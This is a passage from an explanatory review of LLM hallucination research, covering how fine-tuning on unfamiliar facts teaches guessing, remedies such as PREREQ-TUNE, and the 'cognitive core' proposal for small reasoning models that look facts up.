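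These results differ so much because the number of right answers lost by abstaining depends on which questions the model declines. If it abstains on 100 questions that it would have a 10% chance of getting right, it loses about 10 right answers and avoids about 90 wrong ones. At an 80% chance, it loses about 80 right answers and avoids only about 20 wrong ones. GPT-4o seems to have lost so many right answers relative to the wrong ones it avoided partly because it made too little use of its own probabilities.

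The threshold rule discourages this kind of caution. At t = 0.75, a model that declines a question it has an 80% chance of answering correctly gives up an expected 0.2 points, and a model that declines everything scores zero. The hallucination rate does not penalize declining, so developers should report it together with accuracy.

Instead of guessing confidently or refusing to answer, a model can hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask the user a question, as Kalai and colleagues mention. When asked for Kalai's birthday, for example, "sometime in autumn" would have been true and more informative than "I don't know". The best confidence threshold for answering also varies with the task. Someone trying to remember a film may welcome a guess with a 30% chance of being right, but a nurse checking a dose would not.

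## How fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts spreads guessing

Before developers reward a model's own responses, they usually fine-tune it on sample questions and answers. This step can encourage guessing too, because some sample answers contain facts the model never stored. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a base model with no stored information about a man named John Estes. Developers fine-tune it to answer "1987" when a user asks for his birth year. Since the model can't retrieve that answer, it learns instead to reply to such questions with a plausible year.

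John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was an early source of this idea. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, he compared a model's stored facts to a graph and described fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on the graph. If many of the answers in the fine-tuning examples are missing from the graph, the model learns to produce answers whether or not the graph contains them. Including new facts in examples meant to teach a skill, such as answering questions, would then directly cause hallucination.

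### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out what a model should learn from unfamiliar examples. Fine-tuning rewards any change that makes the sample answers more probable. If the model has stored the relevant fact, it can link the question to that fact. If it hasn't, the easiest way to make the answers more probable is to learn which ones are common among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call the resulting answer a "blind guess" because it doesn't depend on the question, and they predicted that models would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

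Researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on four-option questions. In one training set, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to half B and half C.

In a second test, on TriviaQA, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The model then abstained more as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers regardless of familiarity, the model abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

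The rewards affected guessing as the scoring argument predicts. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but learned to abstain when there was no penalty for it.

### What happens to facts the model already knew

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured a different harm: a model may start giving wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. They sampled 170 answers to each question from a base model in Google's PaLM 2 family and called a fact unknown if every answer was wrong, which was true of 36% of the questions. They sorted the known facts by whether the model's most probable answer was right under all ten versions of the prompt, some of them, or none. For facts in the last group, only random sampling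 produced the right answer.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Stopping there made the unknown examples almost harmless. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and the unknown ones had severely reduced its accuracy. The table shows accuracy on test questions that did not appear in training.

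| Facts in the training set | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 passes | Questions the base model always got right, best stopping point | Questions the base model always got right, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
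| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Facts the model only sometimes recalled made the best training material, probably because they taught it to use knowledge it held less securely.

Across training sets with different mixtures, a straight line fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

Each unknown example the model learned therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as a known one raised it. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from training, though the coefficient for unknown examples was smaller in magnitude, at −3.0. For example, learning where places are could make the model worse at naming who founded a company.

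Replacing the answers the model didn't know with "I don't know" in the training data prevented most of this decline. When half the training examples were unknown to the model, ordinary fine-tuning gave 43% right answers and 57% wrong ones at the best stopping point. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, that is about 36% right, 22% wrong and 41% abstentions, or 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than with ordinary fine-tuning.

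### The Biography-Reasoning experiments

Researchers can never be certain which real facts appeared in a model's pretraining data. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided this problem by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They further pretrained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on reworded biographies of about 2,000 of these people. They then used half of those 2,000 as the source of known facts for fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people first appeared in fine-tuning.

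The dataset, called Biography-Reasoning, has one direct question and three reasoning tasks for each of the four attributes, 16 tasks in all. For majors, the reasoning tasks are to name the field a major belongs to (Hsiao's is dentistry, so the answer is medicine), compare two people's majors, and give every other letter of a major's name.

In the first experiment, Dang and colleagues trained a baseline model to answer direct questions about known people only. They then trained four variants, each with unknown people for one attribute and known people for the other three. They also tested the models on 1,000 real questions from Wikidata.

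| Attribute with unknown people | Accuracy on that attribute, baseline | Accuracy on that attribute, variant | Accuracy on real questions (baseline 19.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

The model had learned the test people's facts before fine-tuning, yet its accuracy on the affected attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most 3.2 percentage points, probably because the training set still had known examples of them.

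When the researchers replaced only some of the known people for an attribute with unknown ones, accuracy fell slowly until most were unknown. But when they also deleted the remaining known people for that attribute, even a few unknown ones severely reduced accuracy. They conclude that a small set of entirely unfamiliar facts does more harm than the same number of unfamiliar facts mixed with familiar ones of the same kind. However, deleting the known people also left fewer examples of that kind of question, so the comparison changes two things at once.

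The second experiment put unknown people into one of the 12 reasoning tasks at a time. Accuracy again fell mostly on that task. Accuracy on "What year is the 10th anniversary of this person's death?" fell from 67.7% to 9.1%, while accuracy on the other two tasks about death years fell by less than two points. Adding ten to a year is easy, so the model was probably recalling the wrong year. The effect on direct questions varied, with accuracy on majors falling from 29.7% to 15.7% in one variant but rising to 35.5% in another. No variant lost more than two points on the real questions.

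Dang and colleagues trace the damage to attention, the part of the network that controls how strongly each earlier token affects the one the model is writing. After training on unknown people, the model's attention to the person's name as it began to state the fact decreased, and its accuracy fell as well. A model that relies less on the name and more on the surrounding words will tend to give an answer that fits the question but is wrong for that person.

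Accuracy also fell more on tasks with similar wording than on tasks with the same meaning. It fell by 25.6% on the reasoning tasks that contained unknown people and by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, such as asking whether a birth year is even instead of odd. It fell by 6.7% when the meaning stayed the same but the wording changed.

To test whether attention was the cause, the researchers added a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers. The penalty greatly reduced the damage to the affected attribute and to the real questions. But on the real questions, attention to names fell further with the penalty, though accuracy improved. Changes in attention therefore seem to matter, but not simply because the model pays less attention to names.

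An easier remedy was to finish training with known examples. When these made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy on direct questions returned almost to the baseline. Shuffling the same examples into the rest of the data helped much less. The late examples did not mention anyone in the test, so the model must still have stored many of the facts it had been getting wrong.

### Guessing or forgetting

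Neither study of known facts proves that the model had learned to guess, because new facts might instead have interfered with old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared these explanations by teaching a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names like real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If unfamiliar facts simply taught the model to guess, both kinds should have done similar harm. With a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points and the codes by no more than 4. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names became more like real ones.

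This is good evidence that interference causes much of the harm to known facts. It is weaker evidence against learned guessing, because a model could learn to guess only when it sees a code. The experiment also didn't test questions the model had never been able to answer, which are the ones Kang and colleagues' blind guess concerns.

When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but just 1% of the new facts. It still answered 93% of the held-out known questions correctly, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning. Updating only the feed-forward layers, the network's other main component, did as much harm as updating everything, so the harm doesn't require changes to the attention weights, although attention can still shift when other layers change.

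### PREREQ-TUNE: facts first, then the skill

Liu and colleagues' method, PREREQ-TUNE, keeps new facts and the new skill in separate add-ons to the model's weights. Each add-on is a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a much smaller set of numbers trained while the original weights stay frozen. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a LoRA of rank 64 stores two thin grids with about 3% as many numbers in total. Multiplying the two thin grids gives a correction that is added to each original weight, and removing the LoRA restores the original model exactly.

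If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, the method works as follows:

1. Train a knowledge LoRA on statements of the facts that the sample answers will need, such as "John Estes was born in 1987", each in many wordings. The weights are now θ₀ + Δknowledge.
2. Freeze the knowledge LoRA and train a skill LoRA on the sample questions and answers. The weights are θ₀ + Δknowledge + Δskill. The model can already recall Estes's birth year, so it can learn to answer from what it has stored instead of guessing.
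3. Discard the knowledge LoRA and use θ₀ + Δskill.

The facts in the first step can all be invented, which let Liu and colleagues create several knowledge LoRAs about the same imaginary people. One might contain only Avery Linwood's birth year and another only the birthplace. The skill LoRA then had to learn to write a different biography depending on which facts were present.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on real people, medical topics and PopQA. PREREQ-TUNE used only invented facts for the first two and a mixture of real and invented facts for PopQA.

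| Training | Correct claims in biographies | Claims per biography | Correct claims on medical topics | Right answers on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, real data | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuning on PREREQ-TUNE's data without the first step | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| PREREQ-TUNE | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

Training on the same invented biographies halved accuracy without the first step but raised it when that step was included. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, PREREQ-TUNE cut false claims from roughly 14 to 9 per biography, while true claims stayed at about 7. More than half of its claims were still false, and accuracy on PopQA rose by only 1.5 points.

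Another experiment shows how well the two add-ons stayed separate. The researchers built two knowledge LoRAs with conflicting facts about people who were not in the skill LoRA's training data. For example, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. The model's answers matched whichever knowledge LoRA was attached about 95% of the time. The skill LoRA also retained few of the invented facts from its own training. When used alone, it answered 4% of questions about them correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

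PREREQ-TUNE separates only the facts and skills that fine-tuning adds. The facts from pretraining stay mixed with everything else in the pretrained weights, θ₀. A version that also taught abstention only slightly increased how often the model said "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer, from 85.3% to 85.6%.

### How far this applies to large assistants

Most of these experiments used small models and one-line answers, and some trained for far longer than developers normally would. When Dang and colleagues repeated their first experiment on a model with 32 billion weights, a single pass through the data still cut accuracy on the affected attribute by 74%. But an assistant's training data rarely contains a whole category of facts the model has never seen. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 15,000 ordinary instructions, its accuracy on held-out facts fell only from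 82.0% to 79.5%.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to real post-training. They used 3,468 conversations written by volunteers and tested whether Qwen3 4B could recall each factual claim in the answers. The model could not reliably recall about a fifth of the claims. They then made versions of the data with different shares of known claims, each with the same 302 refusals, and asked models trained on each version for biographies of 500 people.

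| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Correct share of claims | Number of correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

This is some of the best evidence for the original hypothesis, because all three models were trained on the same number of refusals but only the one trained on known claims refused often. The other two were almost equally inaccurate, so the harm did not rise linearly as it did in Gekhman and colleagues' study. The model that refused often also made fewer correct claims, and *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the same tradeoff.

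Later stages of post-training can undo some of the harm. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of Olmo 3 7B from successive stages. The version fine-tuned on sample answers refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and 31% of its claims were correct. The version trained further on preferences and then on rewards refused 229, and 52% of its claims were correct.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) applies the idea to a large assistant, on the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Meta generated questions from the pretraining text, sampled Llama 3's answers, and wrote refusals for questions it consistently got wrong. This shows that a major developer took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how many hallucinations the refusals prevented.

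Published remedies also need independent checks. *FLAME* (2024) proposed fine-tuning a model on its own answers to avoid training it on unfamiliar facts, but Becker and colleagues found this no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retested FLAME and four other methods. None fully reproduced its published results, and on a common set of tests the methods brought almost no significant improvement over the starting model. The study did not test PREREQ-TUNE.

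## The proposal for a model that reasons well and stores few facts

Remedies such as PREREQ-TUNE change what fine-tuning adds to a model but leave the facts from pretraining in place. A more radical proposal is to build a model that reasons well, stores few facts and looks up whatever else it needs. The researcher Andrej Karpathy calls such a model a "cognitive core".

### Who proposed it and why

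Karpathy explained the idea in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his view, pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills the network with knowledge, and it builds the circuits that let the network solve problems and learn from its context. He wants to keep the circuits and remove much of the knowledge.

His main reason is to improve generalization, not to reduce hallucination. He thinks that models rely too much on memory and so do badly at tasks unlike anything on the internet. For example, when he wrote nanochat, a compact program for training a chatbot, he used his own routine to synchronize eight processors, and coding assistants kept trying to replace it with the standard component. He also notes that a model can recite a random sequence after seeing it once or twice in training. People can't, and he thinks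 this limitation forces them to look for patterns.

Karpathy expects a cognitive core to be more honest about its limits. He imagines that in 20 years he could talk to a model with a billion weights that "knows that it doesn't know" a fact and looks it up. But he is describing the finished model, and doesn't argue that removing facts would produce this behavior.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described a similar model a few months earlier. BigDATAwire (2025) quotes him calling it a "platonic ideal" that OpenAI was not about to release. It would be tiny and very fast, with superhuman reasoning, every imaginable tool and a context of one trillion tokens, about a sixth as much text as Olmo 3 was pretrained on. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman*, he said it would not matter whether the model itself contained the necessary knowledge.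 He argues for such a model on the grounds of speed and breadth of use.

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke makes the argument from cost. He points out that a model sorting someone's email still has to multiply through the weights that store the order of the kings of England. Large models are also too big for a phone. Goedecke assumes a model with 175 gigabytes of weights and a phone that can move 3 gigabytes a second, which gives about 58 seconds per token, or 29 if the weights are compressed to half the size. A model small enough for the phone's memory could run all day for almost nothing.

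Contributors to the forum LessWrong discussed a "pure reasoner" in 2025, also mainly as a way to cut costs. They saw a safety benefit too, because people could read the facts the model had to fetch.

*Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge* (Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi, 2026) makes the argument from hallucination most directly. Most models recall facts and reason about them in a single process. If a fact is missing, no separate step requires the model to detect that, so it may fill the gap with something plausible. If the model had to request each fact, the gap would be visible.

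### What the argument from hallucination requires

As a remedy for hallucination, the proposal depends on four premises:

1. Many confident errors occur because a model tries to recall a fact and fails.
2. Developers can remove facts from a model, or avoid storing them, without losing its ability to reason.
3. A model with few facts will look things up or abstain, and not guess.
4. What the model looks up will contain the answer, and the model will follow it.

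The argument from cost is easier to make, because a small model is cheap to run even if it guesses. Someone could therefore build Altman's ideal model without making it any more truthful.

Good evidence supports the premise about failed recall. Models often lack obscure facts, and the strongest ones fail to retrieve many facts they have stored. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026), models with 7 to 14 billion weights gave wrong answers in 66–88% of samples, even on prompts they could sometimes get right. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses. Other errors, such as miscounting letters or failing to apply a fact the model can state, don't come from recall, so a model without stored facts could still make them.

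The premise about lookup has some intuitive support. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. Patel put numbers on the difference for the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, which saw 15 trillion tokens in training:

70 billion weights × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token

The same model keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. This compares storage space, not useful information, because the intermediate results are highly redundant. Still, the difference helps explain why a model answers questions about a book better when the chapter is in its context, although it can also ignore or misread that text.

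### Whether reasoning depends on remembered facts

Goedecke's main objection is that reasoning may need the facts. People learn a technique from concrete examples and can use it more generally only after a lot of practice. A model that lost those examples might therefore lose the technique too. Goedecke adds that if reasoning relies on abstractions, a very small model may not have room for them. Anthropic's research found that a small model asked about dogs activates only a pattern for "dog", while a larger one also has patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet".

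The best reply is that a model can need examples to learn a technique without needing to keep all of them, and that some facts matter far more to reasoning than others. A model that hasn't stored the basic properties of acids will struggle to reason about chemistry, however good its logic, but it doesn't need the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation to do so. Karpathy would remove only esoteric facts and leave a basic curriculum of knowledge in the weights, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't reason on its own.

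Karpathy also suggests how to build the core. Much of the internet is junk, and he believes that large models use most of their weights to memorize it. Capable models could first reduce the training text to the parts that teach thinking. A small model could then learn from a large one by distillation, which trains it to match the large model's outputs. Goedecke explains that distillation works so well because it can use the probabilities the large model gives to every possible token, whereas ordinary training reveals only which token came next. If the text says "one plus one is five", ordinary training penalizes "forty" and "sausage" equally, while a large model's probabilities show that "forty" is a more sensible continuation than "sausage".

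This reply saves the premise by making the proposal more modest, but a model with a basic curriculum would recognize many famous people, places and books while lacking most details about them. Claude 3.5 Haiku was in that position with Karpathy's papers, as were the small Bielik models with famous athletes. Removing only the esoteric facts could therefore create more cases in which a familiar name suppresses a refusal.

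### VibeThinker-3B

The strongest evidence that a small model can reason well comes from VibeThinker-3B, a model with 3 billion weights that the Chinese company Sina Weibo released in June 2026. The table compares the scores that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report for it in *VibeThinker-3B* with those of two other models, one slightly larger and the other more than 200 times its size.

| Test | VibeThinker-3B (3 billion weights) | Qwen3.5-4B (4 billion) | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) |
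|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26, competition mathematics | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 |
| IMO-AnswerBench, olympiad mathematics | 76.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 |
| OJBench, harder programming | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 |

VibeThinker scores 0.1 points higher than DeepSeek V3.2 on AIME26, a difference too small to mean anything by itself, but 12 points lower on GPQA-Diamond, which needs more specialist knowledge. Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, advises reading the scores alongside how the developers measured them. For most mathematics problems, they averaged VibeThinker's results over 64 attempts, and they took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards.

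Memorized solutions are unlikely to explain the results. Xu and colleagues also tested the model on programming contests from April and May 2026. It succeeded on the first submission in 123 of 128 attempts, one more than GPT-5.2.

The developers began with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model, and trained it further in four stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions from stronger models, keeping several different solutions to each problem. A second round used only long, hard examples.
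2. They rewarded right answers in mathematics, then in programming, then in science. Problems that the model solved about half the time received the most weight, since it learns little from those it always or never solves.
3. They collected good solutions from the different reward stages and fine-tuned a single model on them.
4. They rewarded it for following instructions.

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern of scores with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Reasoning that a program can check, as in mathematics, consists of reusable operations such as searching for a solution, testing constraints and correcting errors. A small network can hold these in compressed form because each one applies to many problems. Broad knowledge requires coverage, which means the network needs room for every separate fact. For example, one rule for addition gives the sums of all million pairs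 of whole numbers below 1,000. No such rule gives a million unrelated birthdays, and even the most efficient code needs about 8.5 bits for each (log₂ 365), or 8.5 million bits in all.

The hypothesis fits the distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts, and the mathematics scores support its claim about reasoning. The evidence for its claim about factual knowledge is weaker. Qwen3.5-4B beats VibeThinker by six points on GPQA-Diamond with only a third more weights, so VibeThinker's low score must partly reflect how its developers trained it, not just a lack of room for facts. The OJBench results also fit the hypothesis poorly, because DeepSeek V3.2 leads VibeThinker by almost ten points even though a program can check the answers. GPQA-Diamond mixes knowledge with reasoning, and Xu and colleagues include no test of plain recall such as SimpleQA.

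VibeThinker shows that a model needs far fewer weights for competition mathematics than developers once assumed, which makes a small core more plausible. It does not show that a model can learn to reason without facts. Its base model had already been through broad pretraining, and its later training used solutions from larger models, so this training may have supplied the facts and examples its reasoning needed. The result also leaves open whether anyone can take the facts out of a trained model, or keep them outside its main weights from the start.

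### Whether a model with few facts stops guessing

Storing fewer facts increases the number of questions on which a model could guess. With the hallucination rate as Jackson and colleagues define it,

share of false answers = (1 − share answered correctly) × hallucination rate

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and has a hallucination rate of 80%, so it gives 32 false answers per 100 questions. If its developers removed facts until it got only 10% right, and it kept guessing at the same rate, it would give 72 false answers. To get back to 32, its hallucination rate would have to fall to about 36%.

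Two OpenAI models can be compared fairly directly because they belong to the same family and differ mainly in size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their results without web browsing on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a test of facts about people. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong share of questions not answered correctly |
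|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, SimpleQA | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SimpleQA | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b, PersonQA | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b, PersonQA | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 70% |

On SimpleQA, the smaller model had stored fewer facts than the larger one and almost always guessed when it lacked the answer, so it gave 13 more false answers per 100 questions. On PersonQA, it abstained more often than the larger model but still gave four more false answers, because it lacked many more of the facts.

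More recent small models show the same combination of good reasoning and frequent guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B had reached the general level of GPT-5. On AA-Omniscience, however, Qwen had a net score of −42 and Gemma −45, while two lower-effort settings of GPT-5 scored −10. Qwen's score means it gave at least 42 false answers per 100 questions.

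Other small models abstain readily when they lack an answer. LFM3-1.7B and MiniCPM5-1B, which have very low hallucination rates, are about the size Karpathy has in mind. How readily a model abstains depends more on its training than on how much it knows. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about named subjects, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave accurate descriptions 38.8% of the time. But Llama hallucinated on 30% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on under 3%.

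How often a model abstains also varies from one test to another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which almost never abstained on SimpleQA, declined 56% of the questions in *KGHaluBench*. On the medical questions in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Phi-4-mini abstained on at most 1% and Gemma 3 4B on at most 4%, though neither got more than 42% right in any setting. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B abstained on up to 37%.

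Large models vary just as widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. When the right answer was listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36–49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one should have made abstention the best choice, but it raised the rate by only five percentage points on average. Abstention rates thus depended far more on the model than on whether an acceptable answer was available.

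Studies disagree about whether larger models are better at abstaining. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B abstained nearly as well as much larger models such as GPT-4o. On questions about events after the models' training text ended, models that answered more questions correctly tended to be worse at abstaining, which is encouraging for a model with few facts. But *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to abstain better on questions with no answer.

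The kind of gap may explain some of the disagreement. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked models for computer code that could not work. When a request was theoretically impossible, models with up to 7 billion weights made something up 84% of the time, compared with 32% for those with at least 80 billion. Size made much less difference when a request named a nonexistent software package. A good cognitive core could use reasoning to recognize a theoretical impossibility, but to recognize an invented package it would need either a memory of the real ones or a habit of checking.

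Post-training could teach that habit. But storing fewer facts makes ordinary fine-tuning more likely to teach blind guessing, because almost every factual answer would be unfamiliar to a cognitive core. Its developers would need examples of factual questions where the model should search or abstain, or where the context already contains the necessary facts.

### Whether small models make good use of help

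A model that knows when to search also has to search well. Jackson and colleagues argue that this often requires stored knowledge, since a model that doesn't understand an acronym in a question may search for the wrong thing. They also suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, could suit this work because they can tell which questions to pass to a tool.

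Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, reports that small models from 2024 did poorly even when given a passage containing the answer. With the passage, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it couldn't answer alone (about 21% under lenient grading) and only 58.4% of those it had answered correctly alone.

The method probably makes these models look worse than they are. Pandey took the passages from about 2% of English Wikipedia and chose them because they contained the words of the answer. This small sample contained a match for 76% of the questions, while the best ordinary search put one among its top five results for only 16%. Many of the passages may therefore have happened to contain the right name or date without answering the question. Almost a quarter of the 7-billion-weight model's failures were refusals, and some may have been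 justified. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, retrieval narrowed the gap between GPT-4o and the even smaller Qwen2.5-3B from 42.4% to 9.3%.

Newer models that write reasoning traces still show a weakness of this kind. In September 2026, Lee, Kang and colleagues, in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, studied eight Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models with up to 14 billion weights, using competition mathematics and science questions. They paused a model partway through a trace, had it finish the problem several times from that point, and measured how often it succeeded:

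V = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ all continuations

The researchers called the difficulty an execution bottleneck if V was above zero, meaning the model could still reach the answer by itself, and a knowledge bottleneck if V was zero. They then took traces that had gone wrong and inserted a prompt to reconsider ("Wait, is that correct?"), a hint that came from a much larger model and didn't reveal the answer, or a hint meant for another problem.

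At knowledge bottlenecks, the relevant hint helped much more than the prompt to reconsider, and the irrelevant hint did little. Small models reached these bottlenecks more often and gained less from a relevant hint. They wrote phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" fairly often, but were less likely than larger models to turn the doubt into a better answer. This is a serious problem for the proposal, under which the models with the fewest facts would depend most on outside information.

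The label "knowledge bottleneck" is somewhat loose. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, so some of these cases may have involved hard reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The hints could also have supplied a method along with a fact. Neither point undermines the finding that smaller models gained less from the same sort of help.

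Lee and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to ask for help. The resulting model, FlyBy-4B, can send a question to one of three larger models, which differ in strength and price. They don't see the original problem, so FlyBy can't simply hand it over. The researchers first fine-tuned it on traces in which a single query had rescued a failed attempt, then rewarded it as follows:

reward = 1 − λ × cost if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

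Here λ sets how much the cost of the queries and computation matters. The table shows results on 1,158 problems that Qwen3-4B usually failed.

| Model | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, told how to query but not trained | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to search documents | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on example queries only | 36.4% |
| FlyBy-4B | 46.0% |
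| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.9% |

Access to help alone barely improved the model's score, but training it to use the help more than doubled the score. FlyBy also tended to query when an answer would be useful. At those points, the answer raised its chance of success by 5.3 percentage points, while more reasoning barely changed it.

FlyBy is good evidence that a small model can learn to seek and use help, but it is a poor test of whether such a model stops guessing. It solved only 16.9% of these problems on a single attempt. Its reward was zero for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so training gave it no incentive to abstain when it couldn't solve a problem. The help came from very large models that both reason and store facts, so the system still depended on the kind of model that the proposal is meant to replace.

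Kietkajornrit and colleagues' system from March 2026 follows the proposal more closely. They trained Qwen3-8B as a planner that lists the facts to find and describes how to combine them, but never answers the question. GPT-5.2 wrote the sample plans for 1,596 questions, and the researchers checked that the plans contained no answers. Other copies of Qwen3-8B extract facts from web search results, do any calculations and write the final answer, with instructions to use only the facts found.

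One test question asked for the current age of the youngest chess grandmaster. Without search, Qwen3-8B went back and forth between players such as Magnus Carlsen and Sergey Karjakin until it ran out of space, and gave no answer. Given the planning instructions and a search tool, the same model proposed four steps, even before any training as a planner:

1. Search for the youngest grandmaster ever.
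2. Search for that person's date of birth.
3. Search for today's date.
4. Calculate the age.

The system found Abhimanyu Mishra, born on 5 February 2009, and correctly answered 16. The training also teaches the planner to question premises. For a question about how long Elon Musk has been chief executive of X Corp., the first step in the sample plan is to check who holds the job.

On SEAL-0, a set of 111 questions chosen because strong models with search kept failing them, Qwen3-8B answered 2 questions (1.8%) correctly without search. The system answered 7 (6.3%) correctly with an untrained planner and 12 (10.8%) with the trained one. That difference of five questions could be partly due to chance. The trained planner was also faster, taking 28 seconds per question compared with 41 for the untrained one and 160 for the model without search.

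The researchers don't report how many of the remaining answers were false and how many were abstentions, which is the breakdown that matters most for hallucination. The system separates planning from answering, but the planner's weights still contain all the facts that Qwen3-8B stored in pretraining. The planner doesn't state them because it was trained to plan instead of answer.

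## Whether facts and reasoning can be told apart inside a trained model

To turn an ordinary model into a cognitive core, developers would have to delete facts from its weights. They could do that without harming reasoning only if facts and reasoning depend on different parts of the weights.

Researchers have also measured how much facts and reasoning each contribute to a model's test scores, and have trained models to label each step of an answer as recall or reasoning. These are weaker forms of separation, because neither shows that facts and reasoning depend on different weights. A model could use many of the same weights to recall two dates and to subtract one from the other, and still label both steps correctly.

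### Quick answers and reasoned answers

Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, had 15 open models answer each question twice, once immediately and once after reasoning step by step. They treat the accuracy of the quick answers as a measure of knowledge, and the change that reasoning brings as a measure of reasoning:

reasoning gain = (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) ÷ all questions

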